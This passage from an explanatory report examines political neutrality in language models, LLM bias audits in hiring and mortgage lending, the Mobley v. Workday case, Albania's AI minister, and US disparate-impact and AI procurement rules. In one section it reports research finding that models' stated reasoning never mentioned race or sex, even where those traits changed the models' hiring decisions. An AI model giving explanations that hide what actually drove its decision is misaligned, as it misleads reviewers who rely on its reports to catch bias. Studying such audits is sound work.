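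Whether a position prevents harm depends on whose harm counts. Opponents of abortion believe that it kills a child, and supporters of long prison sentences want to protect future victims, so both can describe their position as preventing harm. Developers do take tradition into account. One of the traits that Anthropic says it has used for Claude since early 2024 is respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions" alongside progressive views. Hagendorff's evidence that left-wing governments do better on health and inequality consists largely of correlations, which other differences between places could explain.

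The test results also suggest that "necessarily" is too strong. GPT 5.4 had the largest liberal lean of the five models in its usual answers, yet it also wrote the balanced answers that both sides liked about equally. A tendency to lean left is still plausible. In the study of 16 languages, all 11 models, from five countries, treated requests about gender, immigration and climate change least evenly, and the imbalance ran in the same direction in each of them. Either similar training aims or similar training text could explain this.

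If Hagendorff is right, the lean comes from values that developers chose to teach. Anyone who defends those values on this basis can no longer claim that the model has none.

### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible, because staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger and the centre is also a political position. They add that neutrality is hard to judge, since we can't observe people's intentions or know what would otherwise have happened. Even a model that was neutral on average could give a biased answer, because its output is partly random. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways of getting closer to it.

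| Applies to | Technique | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Unhelpful, and biased if it refuses only one side |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model offers a related fact | Quoting the current budget can seem to endorse it |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
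| One answer | Output transparency | A label warns of the answer's bias | The biased content remains |
| One model | Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets much the same answer | Users have less control |
| One model | Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares his or her bias | Less fair to other viewpoints |
| One model | System transparency | The developer discloses the model's bias | The bias remains |
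| All models | Diversity | Different models have different leanings | Harder for users to interpret |

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) summarises a test of nine models on 7,314 political queries. According to the summary, refusals got perfect scores for safety but poor ones for usefulness, while presenting several views was fair but risked overloading the reader.

A sceptic can reply that "closer to neutrality" means little if nobody knows what counts as neutral. Some of the techniques also conflict, so a developer who moves towards one moves away from another. For example, uniform neutrality gives a socialist and a libertarian the same answer, while reflective neutrality gives each of them a model that agrees with them. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that until better tools exist, technology executives are in effect left to decide the ideological direction of their models.

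The sceptic's objection is weaker once a developer names a measure. On each of their 20 issues, Stray and colleagues found at least one answer with approval above 0.60 from both sides, and the neutrality instruction in the 2025 study reduced the slant users saw. Both results are improvements by a stated standard, and people who prefer another standard can argue for it.

Personalisation makes the choice between uniform and reflective neutrality a practical one. ChatGPT can remember details from a user's earlier conversations and use them when the user asks about an election. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, Princeton researchers had 160 American users put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off (Tameez, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, CITP Blog, 2026). Outright endorsements were rare either way, appearing in 2 of 576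 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, the answers differed in structure, including in their use of government websites as sources. Declining to endorse a candidate is the easier part of neutrality, since an answer can also favour one through the facts it selects.

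## Language models choosing among people, 2023 to 2026

An employer or a lender can also ask a general language model to choose between people, although nobody trained it for that job. The hiring tests that Hoffman and colleagues studied learned from records of earlier workers, but a language model can score a résumé without such records. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, compare it to a human assessor who has a general idea of what makes a good candidate. The usual reason for calling a learned system neutral is that its weights come from recorded outcomes. That reason does not apply to a language model, which learned mostly from text that nobody collected to predict who would do a job well or repay a loan. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, report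 that supporters still promise "unprecedented efficiency and objectivity".

### Job interviews by an AI voice

The most favourable evidence comes from a study of AI interviews in which people still made the hiring decisions. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these applicants to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 choose. The AI and the recruiters followed the same interview guide. A recruiter then reviewed each interview, along with the applicant's language and reasoning test, and decided whether to make an offer.

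| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed a month later | 46 | 54 |

Almost half of the firm's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would lower retention, and only 13% that they would raise it. About 82% of the people who started work stayed for a month, whether or not they had an AI interview, so the overall gain in retention came from more offers and more people starting work.

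The AI covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics in half of its interviews. Recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs, partly because they more often stopped early when an applicant failed to meet a requirement. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revision of the paper, argue that differences between recruiters add noise to the information a firm collects, and that a consistent interviewer reduces that noise. Goldberg had explained the success of formulas similarly, but his formulas combined information that somebody else had gathered. The revision also reports that the people hired were no less productive.

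Some of the extra offers may have another explanation. Recruiters marked their own interviews in one group and the AI's in the other, and they may have been harder on applicants they had spoken to. They gave the AI's interviewees slightly higher interview marks, although those applicants did slightly worse on the language test.

In a survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI said they felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, and fewer than 100 people across the two groups reported discrimination, so the size of the difference is uncertain. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI. It could interview them immediately, which may have mattered more to them than fairness. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.

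The experiment is good evidence that a language model can question applicants more consistently than a large team of recruiters. It did not test how fairly a model would judge the answers.

### Résumé audits that disagree

Researchers test a model's judgement with a method from studies of human employers, submitting applications that are identical except for the name and comparing the results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in a field experiment at 108 Fortune 500 companies, employers contacted applicants with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than applicants with distinctively Black names. Audits of language models have found bias in both directions.

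*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models rather than chatbots. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 résumés and selected the 10% that most resembled each of 571 job descriptions. The selections significantly favoured White names in 85% of tests, the figure people quote most, and Black names in 9%. When the only difference was between White and Black men's names, the selections favoured the White names every time.

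These results depended on the choice of names. Wilson and Caliskan had used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to match the make-up of the US population. When they used White names that were equally rare, the models favored Black names in 52% of tests and White names in only 22%. The models may therefore have been responding largely to how common a name was.

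That does not make the first result wrong. If common names help, and White applicants have them more often, the screener will disadvantage Black applicants, much as alphabetical order disadvantaged Chinese-Canadian pupils in Toronto. The first set of names is closer to a test of disparate impact, and the second is closer to a test of disparate treatment.

Results differed when chat models read whole applications. Gaebler and colleagues obtained 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a video interview, which they transcribed. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and asked eight models for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones.

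The pattern persisted when Gaebler and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, and when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. In the published version (2025), they suspect that the pattern comes from the later stages of training, when developers try to correct bias. The embedding models had been trained mainly for tasks such as search, which may help explain why their results differed.

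A model can also pass a simple test and fail a more realistic one. Karvonen and Marks gave models résumés along with one of four warnings against bias. With little other information, the models treated Black and White candidates almost equally. Then the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its careers page. The gap in interview rates for one open model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 percentage points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Removing the phrases about diversity from the company's description made little difference.

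Asking the models to explain their reasoning first made the gap disappear, but it came back when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Race and sex never appeared in the explanations, even for 63 résumés on which Claude's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. A recruiter who read the explanations would have had no warning of the bias, and University of Washington research has found that people tend to follow biased recommendations.

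Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal calculations. A model represents the text of a résumé as long lists of numbers. Comparing these lists for Black and White candidates gives a direction along which the two groups differ. Suppose White candidates average 2 along this direction and Black candidates average 6. The method sets everyone to the midpoint, 4, and leaves the other directions alone. It reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The models' scores on a general-knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Someone still has to decide which traits the model should ignore, and only people with access to its internal workings can make the change.

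A model that treats every group alike may still respond to names arbitrarily. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower with a name than without one, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or White candidate.

### Newer models

Gao and colleagues ran the largest comparison across model generations, testing 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged about 24,000 pairs of short candidate profiles for real entry-level jobs and answered only "yes" or "no". The oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. It gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs, but when its answers differed, it favoured the White name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Most also favoured women. GPT-5.4 mini,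 from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

Gao and colleagues think that developers first overcorrected the bias in the training text and then moved closer to equal treatment. This trend is less clear because they tested only one model from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues tested several models from that year, including a version of GPT-3.5, and found that the models favoured women and minorities. A model's age therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the length of the application or the form of the answer may also matter. The short profiles also lacked the company details that brought out bias in Karvonen and Marks's experiment, so a gap that is small in this test may be larger in use.

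The numbers are also hard to compare. Wilson and Caliskan's 85% is the share of tests that showed a statistically significant preference for White names, not the size of that preference. Gao and colleagues' 2.1 points is a difference in how often candidates got a "yes".

### Language models as mortgage underwriters

An early study of lending, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), tested language models on real loan applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more rejections and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gap was largest among applicants with low credit scores. Simply telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed much of it.

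Bowen and colleagues (2025) found similar disparities in several generations of models, including when only a name or location suggested the applicant's race. Simple instructions again reduced the disparities. When the models had no information about race, their recommendations correlated strongly with real lenders' decisions. This suggests the models had learned something about underwriting. But, as at St George's, agreement with people's decisions does not show that a system is fair.

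In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open language models on 8,373 home loan applications that lenders had refused, all for homes in neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each model every application twice, once with the real neighbourhood's income level and minority share, and once with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of the original applications but 34.0% of the altered ones. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not consistently narrow such gaps and sometimes widened them.

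Mistral 7B refused the two versions at almost the same rate, but when it refused both, it usually listed more reasons for the version from the minority neighbourhood. Applicants who want to try again use those reasons to decide what to fix, so an audit that counted only refusals would have missed a disadvantage.

These models are much smaller than the best ones available in 2026, and a lender could leave the minority share out of the prompt. But two of the audits, taken together, show that an audit of a general model for one task is weak evidence of its fairness in another. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest preference for Black names of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested as recruiters, but as an underwriter it refused more applications from Black, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods in all five states studied.

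### *Mobley v. Workday*

When software rejects a job applicant, the employer can blame the software's maker, which can reply that the employer does the hiring. An American lawsuit is testing who is liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from Workday, a maker of human resources software. He got no offers. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability.

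In July 2024 the federal court in northern California dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally but allowed his disparate impact claims to continue, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). Disparate impact claims do not require proof of intent, so Workday could not defeat them by arguing that software has no motives.

The court also had to decide whether anti-discrimination law covered Workday, since it was not the employer. It rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But Workday could plausibly be the employers' "agent" if they had handed over to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) concludes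 that companies selling AI tools may be directly liable if the tools act as gatekeepers. How much the software decides is therefore central to the case. A vendor strengthens the argument that it is its customers' agent if it tells them its product can screen candidates for them.

In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace (2025). Courts grant such approval almost routinely. Supporters of learned systems count a uniform procedure as a virtue, but it also gives rejected applicants something in common to challenge.

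In January 2026, Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had taken that view, while the California court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2017. On 22 June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the central claims, according to CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026). At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations would break the law if true, so the ruling did not settle whether Workday had discriminated.

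### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister appointed an AI system, Diella, for a more ambitious purpose than screening applicants. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) described its role as eliminating human involvement in bidding for public contracts. Diella would assess each bid "independently and objectively", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025).

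Until then, Diella had been a digital assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. Within a week of the announcement, its avatar gave a speech on a screen in parliament, saying it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). This was a smaller claim than that it would take people out of the process, and in its later account of its purchasing reform, the government left the decisions to humans.

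After the initial excitement, DW found that Diella was still greeting visitors to the portal and giving them simple answers. The government also planned assistants for 83 members of parliament by the end of 2026, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. These assistants would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they had missed and suggest responses in debates. Helping a politician win an argument requires taking that politician's side, which is a very different job from judging tenders impartially.

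Diella's avatar has the face of the actor Bisha, who has gone to court over the use of her likeness. She told DW that she sometimes worried about what the avatar would say, including in parliament. By December 2025 the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over alleged bid-rigging. The project still won international recognition in February 2026.

Even a fully working Diella would need instructions from people. Suppose one firm offers to build a school for €5 million in 18 months, and another for €5.5 million in 12 months. Even if the system cannot take a bribe, someone must decide whether finishing six months sooner is worth an extra €500,000. An official who wants a particular firm to win could set that figure or write the contract's requirements to favor that firm before the system received any bids.

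## Neutrality in US lending and procurement rules, 2019 to 2026

Regulators can judge a learned system by what its makers intended or by how it treats people. The two tests often give different results, because a system can learn priorities from its data that nobody chose. By late 2026 the US government had adopted intent tests for lenders and for companies that sell language models to the government. An earlier housing proposal would instead have protected users of predictive models based on the models' inputs.

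### The housing department's defence for models

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enforces the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the act allows disparate-impact claims, as *Griggs* had allowed them in employment. HUD (2019) then proposed a new standard for these claims, with special defences for anyone accused over a model "such as a risk assessment algorithm". Consumer Finance Monitor's *Treatment of models under HUD's proposed disparate impact rule* (2019) explains that a defendant would need only one of three defences:

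1. None of the model's main inputs is a substitute or close proxy for a protected trait, and the model predicts credit risk or serves a similar valid aim.
2. A recognised outside company that sets industry standards makes the model, and the defendant does not choose its inputs or methods.
3. A neutral expert has validated the model.

The second defence had some logic, because a tenant-screening company can inspect its own score in a way that the landlord who buys it cannot. But a rejected tenant would then have to pursue a company they had never dealt with, which might treat its formula as a trade secret.

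The first defence relied on a meaning of "neutral" common in the neutrality argument, that a model's inputs include no protected traits, and extended it to exclude close proxies for those traits. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *HUD Proposes Rule That Could Make it Harder to Bring Housing Discrimination* noted that defendants might get cases dismissed by showing that each factor was neutral on its face and that the model predicted risk. Upturn (2019), a research and advocacy group, objected that a model can have large discriminatory effects even if none of its inputs is a close proxy.

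A simple calculation supports Upturn. Suppose a fifth of applicants belong to a minority group, and each of three inputs is twice as common in that group as among other applicants. A person with one of these inputs has a 33% chance of belonging to the group, so no single input is a close proxy. If the inputs are otherwise unrelated, a person with all three has a 67% chance. A lawyer who checked the inputs one at a time would find no close proxy, but the model could still penalise applicants who have all three.

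HUD dropped the three defences from its final rule in September 2020 but kept a different one for policies meant to predict an outcome. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the rule a month later, just before it would have taken effect, and in 2023 HUD restored its earlier standard. HUD has since changed direction again. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* lists HUD among the federal agencies that have rejected disparate-impact claims or stepped back from them.

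### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The order made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give such cases low priority.

The order's largest effect on learned systems has been in lending. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B from the Federal Reserve in 2011, proposed removing the regulation's effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The bureau adopted the proposal unchanged in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and in force since 21 July.

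Under the old commentary, a lender whose practice disproportionately harmed a protected group could defend it by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. Under the new commentary, the credit act prohibits a practice that is neutral on its face only if it uses criteria that act as proxies and that the lender "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected trait.

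The bureau also deleted the commentary's warning that neutral factors in a credit score could be challenged under the effects test. Regulation B's rules on statistically sound scoring systems remain.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the credit act against car dealers and many other nonbank lenders, followed on 7 August. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the commission said it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context, and that it had never had the power to do so. The FTC announced that both of its members had approved the statement and that it had also loosened some obligations from three earlier settlements involving car dealers. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, contrasts this with the position of Lina Khan, who chaired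 the commission in 2024 and held that courts accept such claims under the credit act.

These changes do not cover all lending. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans. The new rule therefore matters most for credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some business credit. State laws are also unchanged. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites New Jersey's rules and Massachusetts's settlement with Earnest over AI in lending as signs that states will keep examining lending outcomes.

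### Two readings of the credit act

The legal dispute is over the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress wrote in the 1970s. The act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants "on the basis of" race, sex and other listed traits. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this wording covers unintended effects.

The CFPB bases its argument on how the Supreme Court has read similar laws. The Court found support for disparate-impact claims in employment law's ban on actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status and in the Fair Housing Act's ban on acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. Both phrases refer to an action's effect, regardless of intent. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase, so the bureau concludes that it prohibits only disparate treatment.

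Opponents of the rule answer by citing another part of the Fair Housing Act, section 805, which covers home loans. It forbids businesses to "discriminate against any person" in these transactions because of race and other traits, which is close to the credit act's wording. It has no phrase about effects either, yet the Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims.

This is the hardest point for the bureau, which acknowledges that the Court gave little explanation for that part of its decision. The bureau answers that section 805 contains an exemption with no equivalent in the credit act. It protects property appraisers who consider factors other than race, sex and similar characteristics. Appraisers would need that protection only if considering neutral factors could create liability, so the exemption implies that Congress expected disparate-impact claims. The credit act's exemptions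 work differently. One, for example, lets a statistically sound scoring system consider age. Considering age would otherwise be disparate treatment, so the exemption makes sense even if the act covers only disparate treatment.

The two sides also disagree about three other pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Opponents' reading | The bureau's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies could consider "the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited *Griggs* | Congress meant to include the effects test | Congress passed the act, not the report, and the act does not mention effects |
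| Punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was "intentional" | Some violations must therefore be unintentional | Intent comes in degrees, from recklessness to deliberate purpose |
| Two federal appeals courts accepted the effects test, and two more assumed it applied | No court has disagreed | None of them analysed the wording closely |

The bureau's reading is plausible if judges give most weight to a law's wording, as the current Supreme Court does. The opponents' reading better fits what legislators said at the time and 49 years of regulation. Both sides are arguing about what the statute means, so a judge could agree with the bureau about the wording and still think that lenders ought to check their models for unintended effects. The bureau said that "policy cannot override the law" and that Congress had chosen not to impose liability for neutral policies.

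Two lawsuits are testing the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed one, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), on 27 May 2026. The Alliance said the change would increase the risk from lenders' policies and algorithms. Two of the other plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test models for group differences, so they have a commercial interest as well as expertise. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027.

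On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit, in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) quotes one of the organisations representing them as saying that credit discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products". Lenders follow the new rule until a court decides otherwise.

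### One lending model under both tests

An invented example shows how the change affects a model with many proxies. A company that makes personal loans trains a model on its past customers. One input is the average default rate at the applicant's college, an input Earnest used until 2017. Of 1,000 applicants from each of two racial groups, the model approves 700 from the first and 500 from the second. An outside statistician then builds a second model without the college input. It approves 690 and 590, and would earn the company the same profit.

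Under the effects test, the claimant first shows that the second group's approval rate is 71% of the first group's. The company replies that the college input helps to predict default, which is a legitimate business need. The claimant then produces the second model, which predicts default equally well and raises the ratio to 86%. The company loses, although nobody there intended to disadvantage anyone.

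Under the new rule, the claimant has to show that the company chose the college input, or kept using it, in order to disadvantage the second group. The second model is no longer enough to decide the case. The table compares the likely results.

| What happened at the company | Old effects test | Rule since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A manager picked the input to keep one group out | Illegal, as disparate treatment | Illegal |
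| Training gave the input its weight, and nobody checked the results by race | Illegal, because an equally good model does less harm | Legal |
| An audit revealed the effect, and the company kept the input out of indifference | Illegal, for the same reason | Probably legal |
| An audit revealed the effect, and no other model was as good | Legal | Legal |

The third row depends on what "intention" means. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. The decision-maker must have acted at least partly because of the effect, not merely in spite of it. *Feeney* is a constitutional case, and the FTC cites it as a guide to finding hidden motives. If courts apply its standard to loans, a company can know that its model harms one group and keep using it.

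The last row shows that the old test was less demanding than its critics suggest. A company with the best available model could keep it, however large the gap. The two tests differ most when several models are about equally accurate but treat groups differently. Equally accurate models often give different results for the same person, so developers can often choose one that does less harm.

The change also affects whether companies test their own models. Under the effects test, comparing a model with alternatives helped a lender prepare its defence. The same comparison is less useful legally under an intent test, and it creates a record that a claimant might use. Several industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own results. The bureau declined to add guidance, partly because it has no authority over the other laws that still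 require such checks.

### Contracts for language models

The government's second intent test applies to what it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for large language models that agencies procure. That December, the president's budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which explained how to apply them. Russell Vought, the office's director, was also acting director of the CFPB when opponents sued over its lending rule.

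The first principle is "truth-seeking". A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.

The second is "ideological neutrality". Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". "Developers shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

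The memo turns these principles into paperwork. An agency that wants to buy a language model must request four things from the vendor:

- the acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarises the training, the known risks and the test results
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

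An agency may ask for more information if it thinks the planned use requires it, for instance when the public will use the model. It can ask about training steps that affect accuracy, the system prompt, the content filters, and any changes the developer made to comply with another country's laws. It can also ask for the results of the vendor's bias evaluations, such as a test with paired political requests like the one Anthropic published in 2025.

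Agencies do not have to request those evaluations, and the memo sets no minimum score. An agency could therefore buy a model based on four documents without seeing any measurement of its political slant.

The penalties are more definite. Agencies are to write these requirements into contracts as "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end a contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The executive order then requires the vendor to pay for taking the model out of service. Calling the requirements material also increases the vendor's risk under the False Claims Act, which can make a contractor liable for three times the government's loss if it knowingly lies to get paid.

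The requirements apply to all new contracts for language models. Where practicable, agencies should also add them to existing contracts, at the latest before extending those contracts. National security systems are exempt, although the memo encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. Models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences are also exempt, but agencies should still check them before use. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

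The policy expanded further into routine purchasing in October 2026, when a contract clause from the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, took effect on the 19th and the Pentagon issued guidance.

### What supporters and contractors can say

As a customer, the government may choose which models it buys, and the memo does not regulate what companies sell to anyone else. An official who uses a model to summarise evidence has good reason to want one that nobody has secretly tuned to favour a political party.

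Supporters can also defend the focus on intent. If complete political neutrality is impossible, as Fisher and colleagues argue, vendors can't honestly promise it, though they can promise not to insert partisan judgments on purpose. Without the word "intentionally", a single slanted answer among millions might put a contract at risk. The memo also protects trade secrets by directing agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights.

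Contractors have reasons to be wary. Neither principle defines "partisan" or "ideological", so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same answer on immigration or climate policy. Many vendors are resellers who sign the contract even though they did not build the model and know little about its training. The memo acknowledges that the information available will depend on how far the developer cooperates.

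Developers also follow other governments' laws. A company that changes its model to satisfy a European requirement on discrimination may have to disclose that change to an American agency, which could see it as ideological. Disclosing the change does not by itself violate the principles, but a cautious company might build a separate version for each market.

Most developers now write down how they want a model to behave, which creates a further difficulty. Suppose one company instructs its model to recommend stricter gun laws. Another gives no such instruction, but 60% of the raters it hires prefer answers that support stricter laws. Training amplifies that preference, as in the earlier example, until 98% of the model's answers support them. Users of the two models would get almost the same advice, but only the second company could truthfully say that it had not intentionally encoded a judgment.

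The exception for judgments that users can readily see reduces this problem. A company that publishes its model's guidelines could argue that it has hidden nothing, and the executive order lets vendors meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing system prompts, specifications and evaluations. This gives companies a reason to be open about the values they chose for their models, but no reason to check for others they did not choose.

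### Whether intent tests leave learned values unexamined

The CFPB and the budget office both ask what people meant to do, but training can give a system priorities nobody intended. Researchers looked at the health-care score's results and found that it underestimated how ill Black patients were. The score would probably still pass an intent test, because its makers had left out race and had an ordinary business reason for predicting costs.

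One reply from supporters of intent tests is that a company cannot escape simply by inventing a neutral excuse. The FTC cites Justice Samuel Alito's remark that "federal judges have decades of experience sniffing out pretext". Looking for pretext works well against a dishonest manager, who may leave emails or give inconsistent explanations, but less well when software has fitted a weight to data, because there may be no hidden motive to find.

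A stronger reply is that a gap between groups is poor evidence of a fault in the model. The FTC observes that "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently". Much of the evidence on lending supports this reply. Unequal credit records explain most of the gap in mortgage refusals, and a 2007 Federal Reserve study found that its own scoring model did not rely on proxies for race. A regulator who treated every gap as discrimination would often be wrong.

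But under the effects test, a lender could defend a gap by showing a business need. The FTC says, mostly on the basis of legal commentary about employers, that this defence gives little protection in practice. The Federal Reserve thought in 2007 that a statistically sound credit-scoring model would probably have a sufficient business rationale.

Supporters also warn that liability for effects makes companies count people by race. According to the FTC, companies can reliably protect themselves against a claim only by balancing outcomes between groups, which would itself be discrimination. The CFPB adds that lenders may avoid a new method that would widen access to credit if they fear its effects on one group, and that the burden could discourage the use of AI models in particular. Opponents reply that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders balancing their approvals by race, and that the number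 of loans is not fixed, so approving one applicant need not mean refusing another.

The concern is reasonable in some cases. A lender that adds points for applicants of one race is treating people differently by race, but a lender that drops an unnecessary input for everyone is not doing so as directly, even if it used data on race to find the problem. The manufacturer of the health-care score reduced the score's bias by changing what it predicted, without using race as an input. Critics of disparate impact may still object to the motive for such a change, and the CFPB's discussion of the Constitution leaves unclear how far lenders can safely go.

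The FTC also objects to the statistics. Lenders other than mortgage lenders seldom know applicants' race, so investigators often estimate it from surnames and addresses, and these estimates can have high error rates for minorities. The errors are a good reason to be cautious about small estimated racial gaps but not much reason to ignore large ones.

Nobody has measured which approach gives borrowers better results. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that the bureau expected lower compliance costs but had no data to estimate the savings. The bureau thought some consumers might get cheaper or faster loans, while others might have less legal protection or find credit harder to get.

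The criticism applies only partly to procurement, because only the ban on encoding judgments mentions intent. The requirements that models be truthful and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" concern the model itself, and users can report an answer whatever caused it. An agency could therefore find an unintended slant by asking for bias evaluations and acting on users' reports. The memo permits this but does not require it.

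### Rules that look at results

Other governments have told the builders or users of learned systems to check the systems' effects. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Their developers must examine training data for biases, intentional or not, that could lead to illegal discrimination. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for these systems.

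Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect. Rules that prohibit only intentional discrimination require much less of companies and are therefore easier to introduce, as the delay shows.

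Courts can also examine a system's results without an AI-specific law. In January 2025 a South African high court ruled against how the government vetted applicants for a monthly relief grant. The government had rejected people who qualified, based on automated checks of official databases and bank accounts. The checks applied the same procedure to everyone, but a payment into a bank account is not always income, and an official record may be out of date.
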